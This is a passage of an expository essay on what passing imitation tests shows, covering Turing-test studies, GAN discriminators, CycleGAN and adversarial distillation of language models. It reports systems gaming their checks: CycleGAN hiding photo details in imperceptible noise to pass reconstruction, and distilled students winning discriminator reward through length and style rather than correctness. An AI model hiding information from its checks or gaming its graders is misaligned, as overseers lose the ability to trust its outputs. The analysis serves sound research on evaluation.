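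Still, 89% is far too high to be luck, so a pass in San Diego means only that ordinary people could not reliably pick out the human, not that nothing could. How much this matters depends on the skill being tested. GPTZero's success shows that the models cannot write exactly as people do, but it shows very little about whether they can hold a sensible conversation, just as a slight accent may reveal that someone is a foreigner without suggesting that he speaks the language badly.

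A machine can also pass the test that Hager and colleagues used by taking a shortcut. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge. He thought a machine that could tell people from machines as well as people do would show some grasp of other minds. GPTZero beats the human judges by measuring word probabilities, so we can explain its success without supposing that it knows anything about minds.

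### Imitation and ability

The San Diego results cast doubt on the idea that passing for human depends mainly on intelligence. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled, from 36% to 73%, when it was given a description of a character to play, although the description didn't improve its reasoning or teach it any mathematics. Without such a description, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o could write computer programs and explain chemistry and ELIZA could do neither.

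Zhang and colleagues studied the relation between imitation and other abilities more widely. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning images, naming a word associated with another word, and conversation. The three visual tasks were naming the main colour in a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where people's eyes would move. In 72,191 trials, judges saw an answer and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The researchers summed up each result in a single number:

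detectability = ½ × [P(judged human given human) + P(judged machine given machine)]

A score of 1 means judges are always right, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. Human judges scored 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations. In conversations, they correctly identified 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones.

Zhang and colleagues report minimal correlation between how well a system imitates people and how it scores on conventional measures of performance. They show this for one task, image captioning, where the usual measures compare a system's caption with captions written by people. A model called GIT scored higher on those measures than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Other pairs of models had different caption scores but were equally hard to tell from humans. The researchers explain how this can happen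 with the example of a picture of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake imitates them well even though it has misidentified the animal.

Caption scores are a narrow measure, so this does not establish that imitation and intelligence are unrelated in general, but the conversation results also suggest it. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed for human slightly more easily than the far more capable ChatGPT-3.5. Judges who read conversations between two AI systems took Blenderbot for a human 67% of the time, while they recognised conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time. Yet a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples detected Blenderbot more easily than any other model.

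These judges only read conversations that had already taken place. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo directly, the judges were right every time. The model's safety training helped them identify it, because it answered some questions with a statement that it was an artificial intelligence and could not discuss the subject. The researchers then tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, and judges began to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed partly because its makers had trained it not to pretend to be human, so its failure was poor evidence that it could not converse.

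### What the pass is evidence for

Turing thought that if people could not tell a machine from a human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence, and they counted the Turing test results as part of the evidence. They also cited achievements that don't involve passing for human, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with scientific research.

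Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist who ran the PNAS experiment with Jones, interprets the pass differently. (He is not Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the same university.) He doubts that the game tests raw intelligence, since computers now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people do. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he says in UC San Diego's account of the study. He also thinks that the models can appear human but, since they needed the persona, may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

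If the skill being tested is imitation, a model's need for a persona prompt is not a serious objection to saying it has the skill. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability allows a persona prompt to be one of the background conditions. Jones and Bergen point out that someone has to write instructions for any program, including ELIZA, and that developers could build the persona into a model by further training.

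They are less convincing when they argue that simple tricks can't explain the pass. They reason that a successful machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with, so avoiding obvious mistakes isn't enough. But a trick could achieve that too if judges look for the wrong signs, as the judges who chose ELIZA for its rudeness did. The better argument is that ELIZA also had a persona and still lost more than three quarters of its games. A character that excuses ignorance clearly helps, but a machine also has to reply sensibly, and in the right tone, to whatever the judge types for 15 minutes. That takes considerable skill with language, which few people before about 2020 would have expected a machine to have so soon.

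Philosophers disagree about whether skill with language amounts to understanding, for reasons that go back to the Chinese Room. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000) that manipulating symbols can be enough for understanding if the system also has symbols for things in the world and connects all its symbols richly enough. In his view, a machine that passed the test could understand what it said. The San Diego experiment doesn't show whether these models have such connections, because the judges saw only their messages.

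Others think conversation was always too narrow a test. After Goostman's pass in 2014, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Turing had envisioned a flexible intelligence like that of an ordinary person, who can learn anything from tying shoes to school biology. Warwick and Shah replied that Turing had never described his game as a test of human-level intelligence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the game a test of the observer's gullibility. Most of the San Diego judges recognised ELIZA, so this is too harsh on them, but it fits the scoring that allowed a silent machine to pass.

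According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, the *Science* commentary "The next Turing tests" argues against asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a human. The commentary accepts that researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but argues that the habit of comparing machines with people survives in debates about artificial general intelligence.

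Chen and his colleagues can accept much of this criticism, because their case does not rest on the Turing test alone. By the odds formula, the pass should raise confidence in a model's conversational skill a lot and in its general intelligence much less, since a model with the right persona may pass while a better reasoner without one fails. The argument for human-level intelligence has to rest mainly on the evidence from mathematics and science, which comes from tests with quite different shortcuts.

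## Image generators trained to fool a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against an automatic discriminator until the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones. The language models in the San Diego experiment had to fool people instead, and the experiment didn't train them to get past an automatic detector such as GPTZero. GANs are a useful test case because researchers can state mathematically what the generator should have learned and how good a discriminator would have to be to check it.

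*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. The generator, a neural network, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator, a second network, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. They began with images, but a discriminator can also judge text.

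The generator is meant to learn the whole distribution its training images were sampled from, not just to make convincing pictures. If the images are photographs of faces, it should produce each kind of face, common or rare, about as often as it occurs among real photographs. A generator that has not learned the distribution may still produce faces that each look real but together cover only a small part of that variety.

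### How the two networks learn

A single quantity measures how well the discriminator is doing:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

Here D(x) is the discriminator's rating of an image x, between 0 and 1, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from the random input z. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise V, which means rating real images close to 1 and generated ones close to 0. It adjusts the generator to minimise V, which means producing images that the discriminator rates close to 1.

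The training program alternates between the two networks. It draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and changes the discriminator's parameters slightly so that it tells the two batches apart better. It then draws new random inputs and changes the generator's parameters to raise the discriminator's rating of the resulting images. Because both are neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would affect that rating. This provides much more information for improving the generator than a pass or fail result would.

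### What fooling a perfect discriminator would show

Suppose an image x has probability p_data(x) among real images and p_g(x) among generated ones. Its contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), and a little calculus shows that this is largest when

D*(x) = p_data(x) ÷ (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. This is Bayes' rule again, assuming half the images shown to the discriminator are real.

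If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the two probabilities are equal for every image and the best discriminator can only answer 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that nothing else has this effect. Putting the best discriminator into the formula for V gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator reaches the lowest possible value, −log 4, only by matching the real distribution. If a generator never produced bearded men, the best discriminator would rate every picture of a bearded man as certainly real and most other pictures as slightly more likely to be fake.

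In this case the inference from success to skill is valid, because the false pass rate is zero. But the proof allows the discriminator to be any function, and it assumes that training has access to the real distribution, not just a sample from it. An actual discriminator has a fixed number of parameters and learns from a finite set of images. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their networks had no such guarantee, and relied on the fact that neural networks perform well in practice.

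They also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same image. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved that if the discriminator stays fixed, a generator can do no better than to produce, for every input, whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse. Barnett describes an experiment by Metz and colleagues in which the real data formed several clusters. The generator produced points from one cluster at a time, and moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject them. It could fool each version of the discriminator for a while without learning the whole distribution.

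### A limited stock of images

Anyone can notice a generator that keeps producing one image. A generator with a stock of 100,000 convincing images is much harder to catch, and Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can miss it entirely. They considered a generator that only ever produces images from a fixed collection, drawn at random from the real distribution. Leaving out constants, the collection needs about

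p × log p ÷ ε² images

to fool every discriminator with p parameters, in the sense that none of them can find a difference larger than ε between the real and generated images.

A given discriminator gives a modest sample of images nearly the same average rating as it would give the full distribution, just as a poll of a few thousand people gives a good estimate of how a whole country would answer a question. A discriminator with p parameters has only a limited number of substantially different settings, so a somewhat larger sample gets nearly the right average for all of them at once.

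The size of this collection grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator, while the number of possible face photographs is practically unlimited. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. The usual check for memorisation, in which researchers compare each generated image with the most similar training image, doesn't help either, because the collection could consist entirely of images that are not in the training set.

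A generator with a fixed stock of faces is a little like Block's table of answers, but far easier to build. Shieber's argument against the table depends on a judge who can ask about anything. A GAN's discriminator can't request a particular face and only rates the images it is given, so the stock doesn't have to cover requests its makers didn't foresee.

A more powerful discriminator does not fully solve the problem either. Two finite sets of photographs from the same distribution will usually have no picture in common, so a discriminator with no limits could separate them by memorising which picture belongs to which set. It would reject even a generator that had learned the distribution exactly. Limited discriminators avoid this problem. Arora and colleagues proved that, given enough training images, a generator that fools every discriminator of a given size on those images will also fool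 them on new ones, though it may not fool larger discriminators.

Arora and colleagues suggest that if the visual part of the brain works like a neural network of moderate size, generated images could look real to people even when the generator is far from the true distribution. This is speculative, but it would explain why people can learn so little about a generator's variety from a page of impressive faces.

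### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a generator could pass with a limited stock of images, but not that trained generators do. Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures to count the different ones. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way round this by using the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, even though there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator picks evenly from N images, the probability that a sample of s images contains a duplicate is approximately

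P(duplicate) ≈ 1 − e^(−s²/2N)

If a generator can produce N distinct images, the chance that a sample of s images contains a duplicate reaches one half when s is about 1.2 times the square root of N. So if samples of s images contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can produce roughly s² distinct images.

Two generated images almost never match in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program selected the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and they inspected those pairs for any that a person would call the same picture.

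Arora and Zhang tested generators trained on CelebA, a collection of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For the widely used DCGAN, and for a variant that combined several generators, samples of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests each could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of photographs in the training set. A third type, ALI, needed samples of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. Even a million is small compared with the variety among real people. Arora and Zhang point out that most of us know several thousand people and find no doubles among them except twins.

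The training photographs closest to the duplicates showed visibly different faces, so the generators had learned to make a great many new faces rather than copy existing ones. They could produce a convincing face but lacked the larger skill of reproducing the distribution.

Variety also differed between subjects. Arora and Zhang tested Stacked GAN, a generator trained on small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They found duplicates in samples of 50 cars or 50 frogs, but needed samples of 500 to find them for aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships. By the same rule, the generator could produce about 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct ships.

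The estimate can be wrong if a generator produces some images far more often than others. A generator that produced one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would often produce a duplicate within 20 samples, and the rule would then give an estimate of about 400 distinct images. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator has also failed to learn the distribution. That is fair, but the estimate would still be misleading. They treat their figures as upper limits because a better measure of similarity could only find more duplicates. The results still depend on what a viewer counts as the same face.

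The test also needs reasonably clean images. With a generator of bedroom pictures, the most similar pairs tended to share a pattern of visual noise that spoiled 43 of 900 images. The other pairs did not look alike, so the test revealed a fault in the generator but gave no useful estimate of its variety.

In another experiment, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces rose almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but the result is what we would expect from the theorem if generators learn about as much variety as their discriminators can check.

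### Matching the discriminator to the generator

A limited discriminator can still provide strong evidence if it suits the generator it judges. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed this using the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the space of possible images, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other by the most efficient route. If a generator leaves out a whole kind of face, some of the sand must travel far, which raises the average.

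The same distance can also be described in terms closer to a test, as the largest difference in average rating that any judge could find between the two distributions, provided the judge gives similar images similar ratings. A discriminator of limited size can act as only some of these judges, so it can fail to detect large gaps in a distribution.

Bai and colleagues looked for small families of discriminators that, against a particular kind of generator, do nearly as well as the full set of discriminators whose scores change gradually. For Gaussian distributions, a network with a single layer is enough. For invertible generators, whose random input can be worked out from their output, they designed discriminators with one more layer than the generator. If the largest difference these discriminators can find is small, the Wasserstein distance is at most about the square root of that difference,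 ignoring constants, so the generator cannot have missed much of the distribution. These discriminators are also small enough to learn from a practical number of examples without memorising them.

The guarantee holds only if we know what kind of generator is being tested, and the main results assume that a generator of that kind could produce the real distribution. Nobody knows whether this is true for photographs, and Bai and colleagues confirmed their theory only on artificial data. They also noted, as anecdotal evidence, that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones. If so, many generators that seemed to succeed had only fooled a discriminator that was not fully trained. Bai and colleagues suspected that this incomplete training, rather than a basic limit on discriminators, might explain the lack of variety.

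### A generator that no practical discriminator could catch

If a common assumption in cryptography is true, a small generator can fool every discriminator of practical size, not only the one used in training, without learning the real distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. The result covers discriminators larger than the generator. Computer scientists usually take "practical" to mean polynomial size, so that the discriminator grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

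Chen and colleagues assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits into a longer string that no polynomial-size program can tell from a truly random one. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed small number of input bits. Nobody had proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers widely believe they do, and researchers have proved that several broad classes of attack fail against a leading candidate by the computer scientist Oded Goldreich.

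Since each output bit depends on so few input bits, a small neural network can calculate it. The generator in the proof starts with m random bits and produces a longer string of d bits. It can produce at most 2^m different strings, out of 2^d possible ones, so it misses nearly all of them and its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution stays above a fixed amount. But a polynomial-size discriminator that noticed the difference would amount to a program for breaking the pseudorandom generator, which the assumption rules out. (The proof also requires that the discriminator's ratings do not change too steeply.)

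Chen and colleagues extended the result from strings of bits to a wide range of continuous distributions, such as those that many neural networks produce from random inputs. The generator needs only a fixed number of layers, while the discriminators can have many more. Unlimited training data would not help the discriminators. The theorem holds even when another generator of practical size could reproduce the target distribution perfectly, so the failure is not due to the target being too hard to learn.

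Chen and colleagues used Goldreich's construction to stretch 50 random bits to 200, with each output bit depending on five of the input bits. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, to tell these strings from truly random ones. None did better than a discriminator that rates every string 0.5, although the generator could produce at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of the possible strings.

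We can learn little about all possible discriminators from four small networks, so the theorem is the stronger evidence. The birthday test would expose this particular generator, because a sample of about 40 million of its strings would contain a duplicate roughly half the time, while a sample of that size made of truly random 200-bit strings would almost never contain one. But the sample needed doubles with every two extra input bits, so a generator with 200 input bits would require more than 10³⁰ strings.

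The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a generator. Chen and colleagues built theirs on purpose, and they think normal GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one. The way networks learn may favour generators that are closer to the real distribution. The theorem therefore shows that a generator can fool every practical discriminator without having learned the distribution, but it doesn't estimate how often trained generators do so.

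Chen and colleagues also suggest that the target skill may be too demanding. If no practical program can tell a generator's output from the real thing, the output should serve equally well for any practical purpose, including showing it to people. Someone who needs random-looking bits for a simulation, for example, loses nothing by using a good pseudorandom generator. On this view, an image generator that passes this test has the skill that matters, and the Wasserstein distance measures a difference that no user could notice.

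That defence works only if the generator fools every practical discriminator, which is very hard to establish. Chen and colleagues proved that establishing this mathematically, even for a restricted class of fairly small discriminators and a generator whose output is only modestly longer than its input, would be a breakthrough on long-standing problems in the theory of computation. For the image generators in use, the evidence is that particular discriminators have failed to tell their images from real ones.

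### Discriminators in current image generators

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in a series of steps. This takes a lot of computing, so developers use a process called distillation to train a faster "student" model that produces a similar image in one or a few steps. Adversarial losses, which reward the student for fooling a discriminator, are now common in distillation. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes the usual discriminator, a frozen copy of a diffusion model with small trainable parts on top, and *NitroFusion2* (2026) uses the same design. The two-step system treats images from a slower, eight-step model as the "real" ones, so its student fools the discriminator by producing images that resemble that model's output rather than photographs. In *One-Step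 Distillation of Discrete Diffusion Image Generators via Fixed-Point Iteration* (2026), the adversarial loss is an optional addition that makes the images look better.

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained a one-step student with an adversarial loss alone. Their discriminator judges each image from features that a frozen vision network extracts and a random mixing step combines. In earlier systems, developers chose the mixing at random once and kept it throughout training, so the discriminator always received features combined in the same way. Li and colleagues found that with a fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly and then slowly got worse.

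To find out why, they changed the mixing without retraining the discriminator, which could then no longer separate real from generated images. This alone is not surprising, since the discriminator had been trained on only one mixing. In a more informative experiment, they trained new, simple classifiers separately on the old mixing and on new ones. From early in training, real and generated images were harder to separate through the old mixing than through a new one. The student had corrected the flaws that its discriminator detected best, and the remaining flaws were easier to detect through a different mixing.

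To remedy this, Li and colleagues chose a new mixing at regular intervals, every 5,000 steps in one experiment, and quality then kept improving. Their one-step version of SDXL, a text-to-image model, scored better than the multi-step original on FID, a standard measure that compares statistics of generated and real images. FID is limited, since two sets of images can match on those statistics and still differ in other ways, but it is at least separate from the discriminator that the student learned to fool.

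### Photographs hidden in maps

Developers sometimes add a second test to make up for what a discriminator can't check. CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and maps, without examples of the same place in both forms. One generator turns photographs into maps and another does the reverse. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and photographs, but they would accept a realistic map of the wrong town.

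CycleGAN therefore includes a reconstruction test. During training, it turns a photograph into a map, turns that map back into a photograph, and is penalised for any difference from the original. It also does the same starting with a map. The idea is that the second generator can rebuild the photograph only if the map shows what was in it.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and noticed that the reconstructions were too good. One photograph from outside the training set showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. They saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of picture.

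An ordinary map does not record dots on a roof, the roof's colour, or the position of every tree. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a system that drew proper maps could not have recovered these details. If passing meant a perfect reconstruction, the probability in the odds formula that a skilled system passes would be close to zero, and a pass, which usually counts as evidence of skill, would count against it. The better the reconstruction, the more likely it was that the map contained information an ordinary map leaves out.

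Chu and colleagues found the extra information by enlarging areas of the map that looked like a single colour but varied slightly from pixel to pixel. When they increased the local contrast, a fine pattern appeared across the generated map but not across a real one. The first generator was storing the details of the photograph in noise too faint for people to notice, a technique known as steganography.

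They then damaged the faint pattern to see whether the second generator depended on it. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which a viewer would not notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, ruined the reconstruction. Disturbances that varied gradually across the map had much less effect. This suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern and not in the roads and buildings that a person would read. JPEG compression served the same purpose as Pfungst's blinders, because it removed the hidden cue and left the visible map in place.

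In another experiment, Chu and colleagues picked an aerial photograph and an unrelated map, then calculated a faint change to the map that would make the second generator produce that photograph. This worked with almost any map, and the altered map looked unchanged. The changes needed became smaller as training continued, so the second generator was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while the first was learning to send them. The reconstruction test rewarded both generators for this because it scored only their combined result.

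The maps looked realistic and may still have been accurate, since Chu and colleagues did not measure how often the roads were in the right place. Checking this would require comparing the generated maps with real maps of the same places, the kind of paired data that CycleGAN was meant to do without. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel, alongside its three colours, to hold whatever a map leaves out, so that the generators would be less likely to hide it in the picture. They also thought that preventing a system from hiding information might force it to learn more meaningful links between photographs and maps.

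## Language models trained to pass for a stronger model

Developers use distillation for language models as well as image generators, training a cheap student model on the answers of a stronger teacher. Many of the strongest models are available only through services that return only text, so the student has to learn from the teacher's answers alone. The target skill is whatever makes those answers good, such as knowing the facts or how to solve the problem. But a student can learn to sound like its teacher without learning much of what the teacher knows.

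### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups took open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one of these imitators, Vicuna, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested claims of this kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by making their own imitators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on tens of thousands of ChatGPT answers that people had shared online.

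About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues then gave the imitators tests with known answers. One was Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia, such as who sang a particular song. ChatGPT scored 31. The table shows the scores of the two LLaMA models before and after two kinds of imitation.

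| Model | Before imitation | After imitating ChatGPT in general | After imitating only its answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

General imitation, which had impressed the raters, lowered the scores. Some of this drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because Natural Questions counts only exact matches and a model trained on conversations may put the right answer in a long sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. But the imitation models also failed to improve on a programming test and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which wording matters much less.

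Narrow imitation worked much better. The models were trained on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated, similar to those in Natural Questions. So few examples can't have covered many of the facts in the test, and the training probably helped the models produce knowledge they already had. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly does this.

They also measured what the imitator had learned from general imitation. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. In one example, the prompt asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a system by reward. Like ChatGPT, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary.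 But it said REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, though REINFORCE has no critic, and the rest of the answer was wrong too.

A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would find such an answer hard to fault. Training on human approval can also mislead raters, but these models were trained only to imitate text. Gudibande and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings, while starting from a larger model improved both the ratings and the test scores. The ratings therefore had some value, but a model could get a high one with much less knowledge than ChatGPT.

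### Training against a discriminator

The 2023 imitators were trained only to copy ChatGPT's answers. In November 2025, Microsoft Research released Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method that trains the imitator against a judge. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and several open models as students. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

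Training begins with a warm-up in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, much as the 2023 imitators did. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra part that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, D. During the warm-up, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's.

The contest then works much like the one between image generators and their discriminators. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, and the discriminator compares each of them with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Its training minimises

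loss = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability that the discriminator has ranked the pair correctly. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the teacher's answer scores 3 points higher, the loss falls to 0.05, and if the student's answer scores 3 points higher, it rises to 3.05.

The discriminator's score for each of the student's answers serves as a reward. Because text consists of separate words, the student can't learn directly from the discriminator's calculations as an image generator does. GAD uses reinforcement learning instead, in which a system tries different outputs and the training makes well-rewarded ones more likely. It compares the eight answers with one another:

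advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, so a trick that fools it may later stop working.

Chi and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 chat prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each prompt and graded each model's answer against its own. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The student also scored slightly higher on three other sets of prompts.

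This is weak evidence that the student has its teacher's abilities. Before any distillation, the student had already scored 50.0, less than two points behind GPT-5-Chat. On one of the other sets it was already ahead, by 50.0 to 49.9. It is more plausible that this kind of grading barely distinguishes the two models than that a small open model was nearly as good as GPT-5-Chat from the start.

Chi and colleagues also picked the final model in a way that favoured a high score. They saved a version of the student every 50 training steps and chose the one with the highest GPT-4o score, provided its answers weren't too long. When scores vary by chance, the best of many tends to be a lucky one, and a lead of 0.4 points could easily disappear on a fresh test. Longer answers may also have helped, because GPT-4o had instructions to consider the level of detail. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens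 (words or parts of words), compared with 322 before distillation and 329 for GPT-5-Chat.

There is better evidence that GAD improves on plain copying. A student of the same size that only copied the teacher's answers scored 50.6. Human judges also preferred GAD's students to the original models and to the copying students, with a win rate above 50% and a loss rate below 30% in almost every comparison. But the judges didn't compare the students with GPT-5-Chat.

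The copying student scored lower than the GAD student but shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues conclude that copying teaches a model to repeat local wording, while GAD captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". That would make GAD a better imitator, but the crowd workers in 2023 also rewarded style.

### What the score rewards

In another experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a student's answers, then froze it while the student kept learning. After about 300 steps, the student's answers were up to 1,300 tokens long, far longer than the teacher's. The discriminator had presumably learned that longer answers were more likely to be the teacher's, and it could not adjust when the student's answers became too long. When the discriminator kept learning too, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

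Even a discriminator that keeps learning may forget how to detect tricks the student used earlier. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, therefore filled up to half of each batch of the discriminator's training data with answers from earlier versions of the student. Their students scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than students trained with a discriminator that saw only new answers. They too had language models judge chat answers, so their results don't show whether the students learned more facts or better reasoning.

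They also worked out what a perfect discriminator would reward. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, its score for an answer y is

log [P(teacher writes y) ÷ P(student writes y)]

This training rewards whatever is more typical of the teacher than of the student, which can be correctness or a habit of style. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 80% of the time and the student 20% of the time. A correct answer then scores log 16, or about 2.8 points, more than a wrong one. Now suppose that, whether or not the answer is correct, the teacher begins with a short overview 90% of the time and the student 10% of the time. An answer with an overview then scores log 81, or about 4.4 points, more than an equally correct one without it. A wrong answer with an overview would therefore score higher than a correct answer without one.

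This preference wouldn't last if the discriminator were perfect. Once the student wrote overviews as often as the teacher, it would be rewarded only for correctness. But a real discriminator may be unable to recognise a correct answer, and then the student has little more to learn from it after mastering the style.

### The same method on mathematics

Mathematics is a better subject for a follow-up test, because an answer can sound exactly like the teacher's and still be wrong. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a student with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. They compared GAD with several other kinds of feedback, including one of their own.

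In this method, the teacher model reads four of its own solutions and eight of the student's, then writes between 4 and 12 criteria for that problem, such as whether the solution factorises an expression correctly. The teacher then marks each of the student's solutions as meeting or failing each criterion, without seeing which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In a simpler alternative, the teacher gives each solution a single overall mark.

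The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME competition when the student answered without a long period of reasoning first.

| Feedback during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
| Overall mark from the teacher | 62.5% |
| Explicit criteria | 65.0% |

Hong and colleagues proposed the rival method, so they had a reason to want GAD to do badly and less reason to tune it carefully. They also trained every method for a single pass through the problems, while Chi and colleagues used over ten times as many prompts and went through them three times. GAD might have done better with more training, but the other methods improved the student by about 40 points with the same number of problems.

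The most important difference is probably what each judge could check. GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, which solved only a quarter of the AIME problems. For the two more successful kinds of feedback, GPT-5.2-chat, which can solve most such problems itself, read all the student's solutions. Explicit criteria beat an overall mark by less than one problem out of 30. When GPT-5.2-chat wrote the criteria from the problem alone, the student still scored 60.8%.

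Criteria could also lower the student's score, which fell to 47.1% when GPT-5.2-chat wrote them with only one of its own solutions for reference instead of four. Hong and colleagues think such criteria penalise correct solutions that use a different method. The student would then lose marks for not resembling the teacher, which is also the problem with a discriminator.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the task of GAD's discriminator was too easy. If all the student's answers are easy to recognise, the discriminator can reject them all without learning which is best. Because the training rescales the eight rewards, even tiny, meaningless differences between them could then affect what the student learns. Results from Chi and colleagues fit this explanation. GAD worked less well when they skipped the student's warm-up, which left its answers easier to recognise, and using a discriminator larger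 than the student didn't help.

The original student already scored 70.4% when Hong and colleagues let it reason at length before answering, so the gain from 24% to 65% doesn't mean that it learned all that mathematics from its teacher. Much of the gain may have come from bringing out a competence that the short format had hidden. With long reasoning, GAD raised the score by only 0.2 points and explicit criteria raised it by 5.

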